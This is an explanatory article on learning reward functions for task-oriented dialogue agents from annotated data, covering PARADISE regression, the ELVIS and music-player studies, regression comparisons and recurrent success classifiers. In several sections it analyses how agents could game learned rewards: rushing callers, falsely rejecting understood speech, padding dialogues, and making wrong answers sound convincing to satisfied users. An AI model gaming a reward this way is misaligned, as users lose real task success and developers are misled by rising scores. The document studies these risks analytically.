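# Learning reward functions from annotated dialogue data

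## What is a dialogue agent's reward function, and why learn it from data?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people, in speech or in writing. Some agents only chat, while task-oriented agents help a user with a task, such as finding a restaurant, booking a flight or changing an order. For decades engineers wrote by hand the rules that determined what a task-oriented agent did next. In the late 1990s researchers began instead to use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. The reward function is the rule that computes this score.

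The rules of a board game determine who won, so its reward function can be written in one line. No such rules determine how well a conversation went, so one solution is to learn the reward function from examples. People judge a set of recorded dialogues, and their judgements are called reward labels. A statistical model, called a reward model, learns to predict these labels, and its predictions then serve as the reward.

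### A restaurant search as a series of decisions

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short call to a restaurant information system. The caller is a paid test subject told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system greets the caller, who asks for an expensive place that serves English food. The system suggests Cote. The caller asks for the phone number, hears it, says thanks and ends the call. If a turn is one system utterance plus the user's reply, the call lasts three turns, not counting the system's goodbye.

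*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes how reinforcement learning treats a conversation like this. At each turn the agent is in a state, which is everything it has recorded about the conversation so far. After the caller's first reply, the state holds a price range (expensive), a type of food (English) and the fact that no restaurant has come up yet. The agent then takes an action, such as asking which part of town the caller prefers, checking that it heard "English" correctly, querying its database or naming a restaurant. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The caller's next reply produces a new state, and the reward function assigns a reward to the turn.

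Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one dialogue:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Here r₁ is the reward for the first turn and N is the number of turns. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the ways callers might respond. Summing over the whole dialogue matters because an action can lower the reward now but raise later rewards. Asking "did you say English?" uses up a turn, but it may prevent three turns about the wrong restaurant. Many applications of reinforcement learning also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. This hardly matters in task-oriented dialogues, which typically need six or seven turns and rarely go beyond twenty, so *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) sets the factor at 0.99 or 1.

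A dialogue agent never directly sees what the user wants. Spoken dialogue systems handle this by keeping a belief state, which assigns probabilities to the goals the user might have. Agents built on language models have the same problem. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) defines the state of a dialogue as the conversation history and the user's goal, and the agent sees only the history. The hidden goal makes it harder to choose an action and to score the result.

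### The usual hand-written reward

The standard reward function for task-oriented dialogue charges one point per turn and pays twenty points at the end if the dialogue succeeded. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, write the resulting return as:

return = 20 × success − N

Success is 1 or 0. Suppose the line to the restaurant system is noisy, so the agent has to ask the caller to repeat things, but the search succeeds after six turns. The return is 20 − 6 = 14. If the agent instead keeps mishearing the type of food and the caller gives up after ten turns, the return is 0 − 10 = −10.

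The formula treats a successful search as worth exactly twenty turns of a caller's time. A success that takes 25 turns returns −5, which is worse than a failure that ends after three turns (−3). This ranking depends on the constants. Gao and colleagues suggest subtracting a further twenty points for failure, which would lower the ten-turn failure to −30 and the three-turn failure to −23, so the 25-turn success would rank above both. They call their numbers a simplistic illustration, and neither version is based on measurements of what callers value.

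Reinforcement learning for agents that talk to users still typically reduces a whole dialogue to one reward at the end, according to *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

### Who decides whether the dialogue succeeded?

A person or a program has to supply the value of "success" in the formula. In the 2015 paper by Su and colleagues, a dialogue succeeds if the agent provided everything the user asked for about a place that meets the user's constraints, for example the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city. A program can check this only if the developers know the constraints and requests beforehand. They do when they have given a task to a paid subject, or when a user simulator (a program that plays the user) has drawn a goal at random.

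Objective success means that the system met a user goal that was known in advance. Subjective success means that the user says the dialogue succeeded. The two ratings differ for the call about Cote. The task sheet required an address and none came up, so the objective rating is failure. But the caller got everything they had asked for and reported success. The call took three turns, so the hand-written formula gives −3 with the objective rating and 17 with the subjective one.

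The agent did nothing wrong in that call, because the caller forgot to ask for the address, but training on the objective rating would still penalise it. In the experience of Su and colleagues, paid subjects stray from the set task in this way at least 20% of the time. They previously handled this by also asking subjects for their own rating and training only on dialogues where the two ratings agreed. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) used the same filter. The filter discards many calls, and in the 2015 experiments a system trained this way needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones.

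With real users, even the filter cannot be used. Someone who phones because they want dinner has no task sheet to compare the conversation against, so there is no objective rating to check the caller's opinion against. The only option left is to ask the caller, which is intrusive. Many callers hang up as soon as they have their information, and the answers that do arrive are often unreliable.

Language models have changed dialogue agents far more than they have changed this problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test for customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer and the company database at the end of the conversation is compared with an annotated goal state. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds when the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information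 that the task instructions call for, which a program checks by searching for matching text. This is a better way to measure objective success, but it covers 115 retail and 50 airline tasks whose right answers somebody wrote down, and real customers' requests don't come with an annotated goal state.

Researchers also still use subjective ratings. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), human participants played the customer in τ-bench, with assigned tasks such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The database check stayed the same, and participants rated task success in a survey afterwards. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes training on a reward that is closer to a subjective rating. At the end of each dialogue, the simulated user gives a satisfaction score based on whether the issue was resolved and on the user's final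 emotional state.

### What should count, and how much?

Even if success were always visible, the reward function would still need weights. In *PARADISE*, their 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue agents, Walker, Litman and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of two agents that gave out train times. One agent confirmed each item explicitly ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while the other included its confirmation in the next question. The explicit agent completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The researchers who ran the comparison could not determine whether the extra successes or the saved time mattered more to performance.

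Simple measures also do not determine what a dialogue agent's reward should be. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011; first published in 2000) considers three candidates: user satisfaction, task completion, and effort, such as elapsed time or the number of turns. The effort needed depends on the task and the system. Making users confirm every utterance adds effort and clearly lowers satisfaction, but does not necessarily raise task completion correspondingly. Satisfaction alone does not account for the system's need to help the user complete a task. Walker concludes that researchers need a method for deriving the reward function before they try to optimise an agent.

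There are two reasons to learn the reward from data. A learned model can estimate an outcome that nobody can check directly, and it can replace guessed weights with weights that fit people's judgements. Much of the later work on success prediction addresses only the first. A reward of 20 × success − N still uses a guessed penalty for each turn, even if a model predicts the success term.

### The supervised recipe

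*Supervised* learning means learning from examples labeled with the right answer. The survey *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) briefly describes its use for reward functions, a process that can be summarized in four steps.

1. **Collect dialogues.** Developers record an agent's conversations with real users, paid subjects or a user simulator.
2. **Describe them by features.** Each turn or dialogue becomes a feature vector, a list of numbers. The Cambridge restaurant system of 2015 used 617 numbers per turn: 21 for the caller's most likely type of utterance, 575 for the belief state, 20 for the system's action and one for the turn number.
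3. **Attach labels.** A person, or a program that knows the goal, judges how good each dialogue or turn was. The label can be a yes or no, or a score.
4. **Fit a model.** Training adjusts a function f until f(x), computed from the features x, comes close to the label y on the labelled examples. For a new dialogue, f(x) then supplies the reward.

Fitting the model is a regression problem if the labels are scores and a classification problem if they are categories such as success and failure. According to the survey, complicated features require so many labels that the method becomes too costly.

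The recipe gets around the hidden goal because it needs the goal only in the third step, if at all. After that, the model works from the conversation. In the call about Cote, the features record a request for an expensive English restaurant, a suggestion, a request for a phone number and an answer. A model that has learned to check whether the agent supplied what the caller requested should score this call as a success, since the address appears only on the task sheet. Su and colleagues built their reward model to make this judgement.

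### Two kinds of annotation

Dialogue data can be annotated with two kinds of labels. Feature labels record what happened in a dialogue, such as the caller requesting a phone number or the system mishearing a word. Outcome labels record how good the dialogue was, such as whether the search succeeded or what rating out of five the caller would give. Only outcome labels can serve as reward labels. The recipe uses feature labels in its second step and outcome labels in its third.

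| Work | Feature labels (what happened) | Outcome labels (how good it was) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Which item of the task each utterance concerns; whether it repairs a misunderstanding | Users' satisfaction ratings |
| Walker | How much of each utterance the system understood; interruptions; timeouts | Users' answers to a satisfaction survey |
| Su and colleagues | Type of user utterance, belief state, system action, turn number | Success or failure against a simulated user's goal |

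A large annotated corpus may therefore contain no reward labels. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started from five existing dialogue collections. The collections already had labels for users' actions, with 234 categories in one of them, but the researchers had to hire 40 annotators to label satisfaction. The annotators rated 6,800 dialogues, and the individual user utterances in them, on a scale from 1 to 5.

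The two kinds of label also cost money at different times. Outcome labels are needed only to fit the model. Walker and colleagues point out that they no longer need to collect satisfaction ratings once they have solved for the weights. But the model needs feature labels every time it scores a dialogue. Walker studied a system that read out email over the phone, and measured its understanding by comparing recordings with the system's logs by hand. If a caller said "Read my messages from Kim" and the system caught only "Read", the utterance scored 0.5. Comparing by hand is feasible for the 219 dialogues in the training set, but an agent that learns from live calls would need someone to do it after every call. The restaurant system's 617 numbers come from the running software and need no annotator.

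A judgement of task success can be either an input to the model or what the model predicts. In the email study, the model uses the user's report of having completed the task as one input for predicting satisfaction. In the restaurant work, the model predicts task success itself. A model of the first kind cannot score a real user's dialogue until somebody has supplied the success judgement, so it solves the problem of setting the weights but not the problem of the hidden goal.

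### Why this is an alignment question

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. An agent trained on a learned reward instead pursues whatever the reward model scores highly, and that model was fitted to only a limited set of labelled dialogues. In Su and colleagues' 2016 data, successful calls lasted fewer than ten turns on average. A model fitted to such data could treat brevity as a sign of success, and an agent could then raise its score by rushing callers.

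Hand-designed rewards carry a similar risk. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports that naively designed rewards for individual turns lowered a customer-service agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points. The developers could see the drop because the agent was working on benchmark tasks with known goals. With real customers, whose goals nobody has written down, the success rate could fall for some time without developers noticing, because the reward would still be rising.

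## How is a reward fitted by regression on dialogue features?

Linear regression is the simplest way to fit a reward model to scores. It predicts each score as a weighted sum of measurements. Walker and colleagues applied it to dialogue agents in 1997 with PARADISE, short for "paradigm for dialogue system evaluation". They proposed measuring how well each dialogue achieved its task and how much it burdened the user, asking users how satisfied they were, and finding the weights that best predict the users' answers. As far as they knew, nobody had used satisfaction to set such weights before. They aimed to compare finished agents, but the same formula can score an agent's dialogues during training.

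### Task success and dialogue costs

To measure success, Walker and colleagues list the items of information that a dialogue has to get across. Their simplified train timetable has four: departure city, arrival city, morning or evening, and departure time. Each test user receives a scenario with known right answers. An evaluator compares these with the values that the user and the agent actually exchanged, and summarises the matches over a set of dialogues as kappa (κ):

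κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of items that match the scenario. P(E) is the share that would match by chance, calculated as the sum of (tᵢ/T)² over all possible values, where tᵢ is how often the scenarios call for value i and T is the total number of items. Kappa is 1 if everything matches and 0 if the agent does no better than chance.

Walker and colleagues made up results for 100 dialogues with each of two agents, loosely based on a real comparison of two train enquiry agents. Agent A confirms each item explicitly and gets 79.5% of the items right. Chance alone would give 7.9%, so its kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777. Agent B includes its confirmations in the next question, gets 59% right and has a kappa of 0.555.

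Kappa corrects for chance, which lets developers compare agents whose tasks differ in difficulty. It also gives partial credit to a dialogue that gets three out of four items right. But an agent that finds an express train scores no higher than one that finds a slow local train. Kappa also requires a scenario with known answers, because it measures objective success.

A cost is any behaviour that developers want to minimise. The paper's example uses two costs, the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances, which clear up misunderstandings. In a sample dialogue, Agent A mishears "Torino" as "Trento", and 10 of the 23 utterances are repairs. The matching dialogue with Agent B has 10 utterances. Its repair count is 0.5 because the caller corrects the city and gives the time of day in the same sentence.

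### From satisfaction ratings to weights

Kappa never exceeds 1, while a dialogue can contain 75 utterances, so weights on the raw numbers would not be comparable. Walker and colleagues therefore convert every measure to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

A dialogue with 23 utterances, in a set that averages 38.6 with a standard deviation of 18.9, has a z-score of −0.83. The performance of a dialogue is then

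Performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − … − wₙ × N(cₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the costs, and α and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Any choice of weights leaves gaps between the predicted and the actual satisfaction. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible.

The paper works through an example with 16 dialogues, eight per agent. All of its data are hypothetical, including the satisfaction ratings, which run from 1 to 6. A first regression uses kappa, utterances and repairs. The number of utterances turns out not to be significant, partly because dialogues with many repairs are also long (the correlation is 0.91). A second regression without it gives

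Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

Both weights are in standard deviations. If a dialogue has one standard deviation more repairs than another and the same kappa, the formula predicts that its user will be 0.78 standard deviations less satisfied. Multiplying the performance by the standard deviation of the ratings (1.84) and adding their mean (2.75) turns it back into a rating. For three of the hypothetical users, this gives:

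| User | Agent | κ | Repairs | Performance | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 10 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 8 | A | 0.19 | 30 | −1.37 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two terms explain 92% of the variance in the ratings, but the last prediction is below any rating in the data, which can happen because a weighted sum has no minimum or maximum.

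The original comparison of train agents left open whether A's extra successes outweigh B's shorter dialogues. With the fitted weights, B scores higher on the hypothetical data, with an average performance of 0.44 against A's −0.44, although the difference is not statistically significant with 16 dialogues (p < .07).

Walker and colleagues also apply the weights to parts of a dialogue. For the exchanges that correct a misheard departure city, Agent A's method scores −0.28 and Agent B's 0.45. A reward for parts of a dialogue would give a learning agent more information than a single score at the end. But this use of the weights assumes that whatever makes users satisfied with whole calls also makes a single exchange good, which Walker and colleagues say needs testing.

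### Training an email agent on the fitted reward

Walker used the method to train ELVIS (Email Voice Interactive System), the agent that reads out email over the phone. First, 73 people each called ELVIS three times, which produced 219 dialogues. Each call had two tasks, such as finding the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim. ELVIS chose at random between leading the conversation itself ("system initiative") and letting the caller lead ("mixed initiative"). It also randomly chose one of three ways to summarise a folder and one of three ways to respond when several messages matched a request.

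After each call, the users reported whether they had completed the task and filled in a satisfaction survey. Its nine questions included whether ELVIS had understood them, whether the message was easy to find, whether the pace was right and whether they would use ELVIS regularly. Walker converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added them up. (The paper gives the range of the total as 8 to 40, which would fit eight questions.)

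A stepwise regression, which keeps only the measures that contribute significantly, produced four terms:

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

All four features are normalised. Completion is the user's yes-or-no report of whether the task was completed, which had predicted satisfaction better than kappa in earlier work. Recognition is a score for how well ELVIS understood the caller over the whole call. Interruptions and rejections are rates per utterance. A rejection is a turn in which ELVIS had low confidence in what it heard and told the caller it had not understood.

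The function explains 39% of the variance in satisfaction, far less than the 92% in the made-up example. Walker checked it by tenfold cross-validation, fitting the weights on 90% of the dialogues and testing them on the other 10%. On average, the function explained 37% of the variance in the dialogues used for fitting and 38% in the held-out ones, so it was not merely overfitted to its data. But Walker split the data by dialogue and each person had made three calls, so most held-out calls probably came from people whose other calls had helped to set the weights. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well the function predicts satisfaction for new users.

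To train the policy, Walker used the performance of each call as the reward in its final state and set all other rewards to zero. ELVIS has 13 state variables with 110,592 possible combinations, too many to learn about from 219 calls. Walker kept only the four variables that track whether ELVIS knows the user's name, who leads, how far the tasks have progressed, and whether the user wants to read or summarise. This left 18 states. One state offers two options and twelve offer three, so there are 2 × 3¹² = 1,062,882 possible policies.

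No one has to try these policies one at a time. The logs show how often each action in each state led to each next state, and from these frequencies Walker calculated the value U of every action by value iteration:

U(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max U(a′, s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is the average value of the states it leads to, assuming that ELVIS acts as well as possible from then on. Repeating the calculation carries the final rewards back to the earlier choices. The repetition stops when the values barely change, and the policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

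Under the learned policy, ELVIS led the conversation and gave a full summary of the inbox at the start and shorter ones later. When several messages matched, it listed them and started reading the first. Walker tested a slightly different policy that always used the short summaries, because ELVIS could not track a caller's progress on tasks outside the experiment. Six new users made 18 calls. Average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = .047).

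This is weak evidence for the fitted reward. The baseline agent chose at random, and the training calls in which ELVIS led already averaged 28.9. The terms of the reward also explain little of the gain. Reported completion rose from 85% to 94%, but recognition and rejections hardly changed, and interruptions increased from 3.7 to 7.8 per call.

The test shows how much the choice of reward matters. The test calls averaged 25.8 user turns, compared with 20.0 for the training calls, but the fitted function has no term for length. The hand-written reward of 20 × success − N, with users' own reports as the success term, would have scored the test calls at about −7 and the training calls at −3, ranking the policy that users preferred below random choice.

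### Can a fitted weight be a bad incentive?

The weight on rejections is positive (0.15), which means that among calls with equal completion, recognition and interruptions, those with more rejections had slightly more satisfied users. When the fitted function is used as a reward, this weight increases ELVIS's reward for telling callers that it did not understand them.

Users probably did not enjoy rejections. When the caller led, 8% of utterances were rejected and satisfaction was 25.0, compared with 4% and 28.9 when ELVIS led. The weight on rejections is most likely positive because Walker computed the recognition score partly from the rejections, so the two terms overlap. The regression divides the credit between them, and the weight on rejections describes only their relationship to satisfaction once the recognition score is accounted for. The positive weight may also reflect a real benefit,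 since rejecting an utterance that ELVIS has misrecognized is better than reading out the wrong message.

ELVIS could not exploit this weight directly, because its responses to low confidence were fixed and it learned only who should lead and how to summarise and read. An agent that could also choose how confident it must be before acting would have a reason to reject speech it had understood correctly, unless its recognition score fell enough to cancel the gain.

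The hypothetical train data have a less obvious version of the same problem. Walker and colleagues dropped the number of utterances because it was correlated with the number of repairs and so added almost nothing to the prediction. But that correlation need not hold once an agent is trained to maximize the fitted reward. The agent could add any number of pointless utterances without lowering its reward, as long as they were not repairs.

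### A reward fitted before the agent exists

ELVIS had to be working before anyone could collect calls to learn from. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, avoided this problem with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which users believe they are talking to a machine but a hidden person plays the system. Six "wizards" acted as a voice-controlled music player for 21 people in a driving simulator. To imitate speech recognition errors, a program deleted words from some requests before the wizards saw them. The wizards could read search results aloud or show them on a screen, and they often chose badly. For example, one answered a driver's request for music by Björk with a list of 43 items.

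Rieser and Lemon used stepwise regression to predict Task Ease, the average of two survey questions about how easy the task was:

Task Ease = −20.2 × length + 11.8 × completion + 8.7 × presentation score

Length is the number of turns. The presentation score is an average of survey answers about how the system presented its results. A simulated user cannot fill in a survey, so Rieser and Lemon fitted curves that predict this score from the number of items presented. The curve for lists on the screen peaks at about 15 items, while the one for spoken lists is a falling line that is negative from four items on. The reward is therefore already partly non-linear.

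The regression explained only 14% of the variance in Task Ease. Rieser and Lemon still used it as the reward function, and trained a policy in about 20,000 dialogues with a user simulator built from the same experiment. The baseline policy imitated the average wizard. Then 17 people tried both policies in 204 dialogues, typing their requests so that recognition errors would not affect the results.

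| Average with real users | Imitation of the wizards | Policy trained on the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5.86 | 5.07 |
| Items shown on screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −628.2 | 37.6 |
| Task Ease rating | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Would use it in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |

The trained policy earned a much higher reward, but it was trained to maximise that reward. Users' ratings are better evidence, and users also rated the trained policy higher (p < .001). A reward that predicts individual ratings poorly can therefore still produce an agent that people prefer. One reason may be that the imitation policy was easy to beat. It had no upper limit on the length of its lists and once displayed 283 items in simulation. Neither Rieser and Lemon nor Walker, in the ELVIS study, trained a policy on a hand-written reward, so we cannot tell from these tests whether fitted weights are better than sensible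 guesses.

Rieser and Lemon then refitted the regression to the new users' ratings. Longer dialogues still lowered Task Ease and better presentation still raised it, and the regression explained much more of the variance than before, 48% and 55% for the two policies. They concluded that the reward was relatively stable. However, task completion dropped out of the function because users had completed almost all of the tasks, and regression cannot give weight to a feature that hardly varies. A developer who fits the next reward to ratings of a good agent could therefore end up with a reward that puts no value on finishing the task.

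### Is a weighted sum the right form?

Walker and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had assumed the terms could be added up, and that interactions between them might be needed to fit later data. According to El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, Lars Bo Larsen objected in 2003 that there was no theoretical or experimental basis for representing performance as a linear function of task completion and costs. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, also criticised the ratings, arguing that researchers mostly put together their satisfaction surveys ad hoc, including those for PARADISE, and rarely checked whether the surveys measured what they were supposed to.

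Some experiments supported the linear form by then. In 2000 Walker, Kamm and Litman reported in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE* that functions fitted to some of their data generalised well across three spoken dialogue systems. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) mentions a PARADISE user study with 544 dialogues and 42 hours of speech. But a function that generalises across systems can still miss much of what matters to users. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues found in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well in conversations with librarians. One feature that helped was how often the speakers talked over each other while off the task, presumably a sign of rapport.

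Fitting other kinds of function to the same ratings directly tests Larsen's first objection. Georgila (2022) did this in *Comparing Regression Methods for Dialogue System Evaluation on a Richly Annotated Corpus*, with 500 training calls and 506 test calls to eight flight-booking systems. Each call had 16 features: nine for durations and numbers of speech acts, six for the details the system had filled in or confirmed, and one for the speech recognition error rate. The models predicted five ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

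Georgila compared ordinary linear regression with three alternatives. Ridge regression is also linear, but adds a penalty for large weights, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small data set. Support vector regression and Gaussian process regression use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are, so they can fit curves. A Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

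The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) in predicting one of the ratings, how easy the task was. Always predicting 3 gives an error of 1.471.

| Training dialogues | Linear | Ridge | Support vector | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (about 100) | 1.794 | 1.446 | 1.382 | 1.366 |
| 40% | 1.560 | 1.415 | 1.382 | 1.359 |
| 60% | 1.440 | 1.397 | 1.348 | 1.332 |
| 80% | 1.414 | 1.369 | 1.296 | 1.278 |
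| 100% (500) | 1.428 | 1.376 | 1.303 | 1.279 |

With 100 or 200 training dialogues, ordinary linear regression did worse than always answering 3, and this was true of all five ratings. Most of the early failure is due to the lack of data. Ridge regression is just as linear, and at 100 dialogues it removes about four fifths of the gap between ordinary regression and the Gaussian process. With all 500 dialogues, the curved models still have a lead over ridge regression of about a tenth of a rating point. Larsen was right that the linear form is not the best one, but the cost of using it is modest. (Non-linear models are also common where the labels are categories, as in classifiers of interaction quality.)

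Missing information is at least as big a problem. The Gaussian process predictions of task ease had a correlation of only 0.49 with the real ratings. When Georgila added one more feature, whether the user thought the task was complete, the correlation rose to 0.63 and the error fell to 1.145. Adding this feature improved the predictions more than switching from ridge regression to a Gaussian process did. But an agent cannot get this feature from its own logs, because it depends on what the user wanted.

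El Asri and colleagues ran into the same limit with a different kind of regression. Their data were 740 calls to a system that booked visits from telephone technicians, each with an overall rating from −1 to 1. One of their two methods assigns a reward to each step from one phase of the dialogue to the next, rather than weighting features of the whole call. It chooses these rewards so that their sum is as close as possible to the call's rating. On 200 held-out calls, the sum differed from the rating by 0.29 on average. Some of the worst errors were on calls in which the user had accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned. Users rated these calls badly, but the model scored them highly because its input showed only that the call had ended with a booking.

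None of these comparisons resolves Larsen's second objection, because a more flexible model predicts the survey answers more accurately whether or not the survey measures anything worth maximising.

### PARADISE with a language-model assistant

Researchers still use PARADISE. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied it to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant built on a language model. Programmers used the assistant to judge whether the code of a health records system met requirements taken from US privacy law, such as having procedures for creating passwords. Two experts had worked out the right answers in advance.

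The researchers started with 21 candidate predictors for 32 dialogues and removed the least significant one at a time until three remained:

Satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N("given data" turns) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns)

They interpret this as advice to be concise, avoid dumping information and take the initiative. The last version with four predictors explained 42% of the variance, so the final function explains somewhat less. It is also fragile. The regression explained 73% with all 21 predictors, but that is easy to achieve with so few dialogues. Georgila's linear models failed with about six training dialogues per feature, and this study began with one and a half per predictor. The interpretation of the second term is also doubtful, because the count of "given data" turns correlates at 0.98 with the total number of turns, which the researchers had removed for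 that reason. The weight could equally well be a penalty for long conversations, as in the hand-written reward.

Task success was the last predictor to drop out (p = .134), but the sample was too small for this to show that success was irrelevant to users. A separate comparison in the same study is more worrying, because the programmers gave the assistant's answers average scores of 3.27 to 3.34 out of 4 even though the answers often didn't match the experts'. For accuracy against the experts' answers, the assistant scored only 0.38 out of 1 for judging whether a requirement was met and 0.20 for finding the relevant code. In one case the assistant cited code for resetting passwords as evidence of a procedure for creating them, and the participant strongly agreed.

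Satisfied users of the email and music agents had usually got what they wanted and could tell that they had. The programmers often could not tell whether an answer was right, so a reward fitted to their satisfaction would be high for answers that sound right. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn, "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect this would make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing without improving its accuracy.

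## How is a reward fitted by classifying dialogues?

A classifier assigns each dialogue to a category, such as success or failure, instead of predicting a score as a weighted sum. The PARADISE formulas could score a call only after somebody had judged whether the task was complete. A success classifier estimates this judgement, so developers can put its output into the hand-written reward, 20 × success − N. Other classifiers predict a rating on a short scale, which developers convert into a reward.

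### A network that judges success

Su and colleagues built their 2015 success classifier for a telephone system that covers about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Callers can narrow the search by area, price range and type of food, then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. The researchers chose the classifier's inputs by considering what a person would need to know to judge from a transcript whether the call succeeded.

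The 617 numbers that describe a turn include 575 probabilities for the belief state, such as the probability that the caller wants English food. The type of user utterance and the system's action each appear as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the turn number is given as a percentage of the 30 turns allowed.

A three-turn call therefore produces 1,851 numbers and a ten-turn call 6,170, but a simple regression or classification model needs inputs of a fixed length. Su and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads one turn at a time and keeps a running summary of the call. In its standard form, the network updates the summary as follows:

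hₜ = σ(W fₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here fₜ is the feature vector of turn t, hₜ is the summary after that turn (300 numbers), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights W, U and b. Because each summary depends on the previous one, the network can carry forward a caller's request for a phone number until the system provides it. After the last turn, an output layer converts the final summary into one prediction for the whole call.

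W and U alone contain about 275,000 weights, whereas Walker's reward for the email agent had four. A few hundred calls provide far too few labels to fit 275,000 weights, so Su and colleagues generated labelled calls with a user simulator. The simulated user tells the system every part of its goal, so objective success in these calls means that the system provided everything the user asked for. The classifier should detect the same thing in calls from real people.

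### Three possible targets

Su and colleagues trained the network to predict three different things:

| Target | Output | Training loss | Reward for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Probability p of success | Cross-entropy | 20 if p > 0.5, minus 1 per turn |
| One class per possible return | A probability for each return | Cross-entropy | The predicted return |
| The return itself | Any number | Squared error | The predicted return |

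Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes. If p is the predicted probability that a call succeeded, the loss is −log p if it did and −log(1 − p) if it failed. With p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a successful call and 2.30 for a failed one.

With at most 30 turns, the return is a whole number from −30 (failure at the limit) to 19 (success in one turn), which gives 50 possible classes. If the true return is 14, ordinary cross-entropy would penalize predictions of 13 and −20 equally. Su and colleagues therefore spread each training label over the neighbouring returns, so that near misses are penalized less. The squared error, (predicted return − actual return)², already penalizes near misses less and needs no adjustment. Both kinds of return prediction already include the penalty for each turn, so the agent receives no separate one.

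With 18,000 training dialogues, the choice of target made little difference. All the models classified success with over 93% accuracy, and the recurrent network's estimates of the return were typically off by about 3 points. The error rose to about 5 points on a second test set, in which the rate of simulated speech errors varied from 0 to 45%. With only 1,000 training dialogues, the success-or-failure classifier was the most accurate. This is plausible, since a program can count the turns exactly, which leaves the call's success as the only unknown part of the return. Su and colleagues also tried a convolutional network, which scans the whole call for short patterns, but the recurrent network did better in most cases.

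These accuracies come from simulated calls, which are easier to classify than real ones. Su and colleagues (2018) plotted the simulated test dialogues and found that most successes were short, while most failures ran until the 30-turn limit, so the number of turns alone would separate many of the successes from the failures. Real callers give up whenever they lose patience, so their failed calls can be any length.

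### Training with paid users

A better test is whether the classifier can train a good agent. Su and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used their calls to train policies from scratch. Three policies were trained with rewards from the success-or-failure network. Another three were trained with rewards based on the set task, using only calls where the objective and subjective ratings agreed.

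Each policy learned from 500 dialogues. The classifier could use every call, while the baseline had to discard many. The researchers then switched learning off and collected 300 more calls for each group:

| | Baseline that knew the tasks | Success classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to get 500 training dialogues | about 850 | 500 |
| Subjective success | 84.9% (± 2.2) | 89.5% (± 1.7) |
| Quality rating, 0 to 5 | 3.77 (± 0.09) | 3.94 (± 0.07) |

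The margins are standard errors. The 4.6-point difference in success is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and Su and colleagues claim only that the classifier did at least as well. That is still a useful result because the classifier never saw the callers' tasks. But the researchers did give callers set tasks, because they had no real service to attract people who wanted a restaurant.

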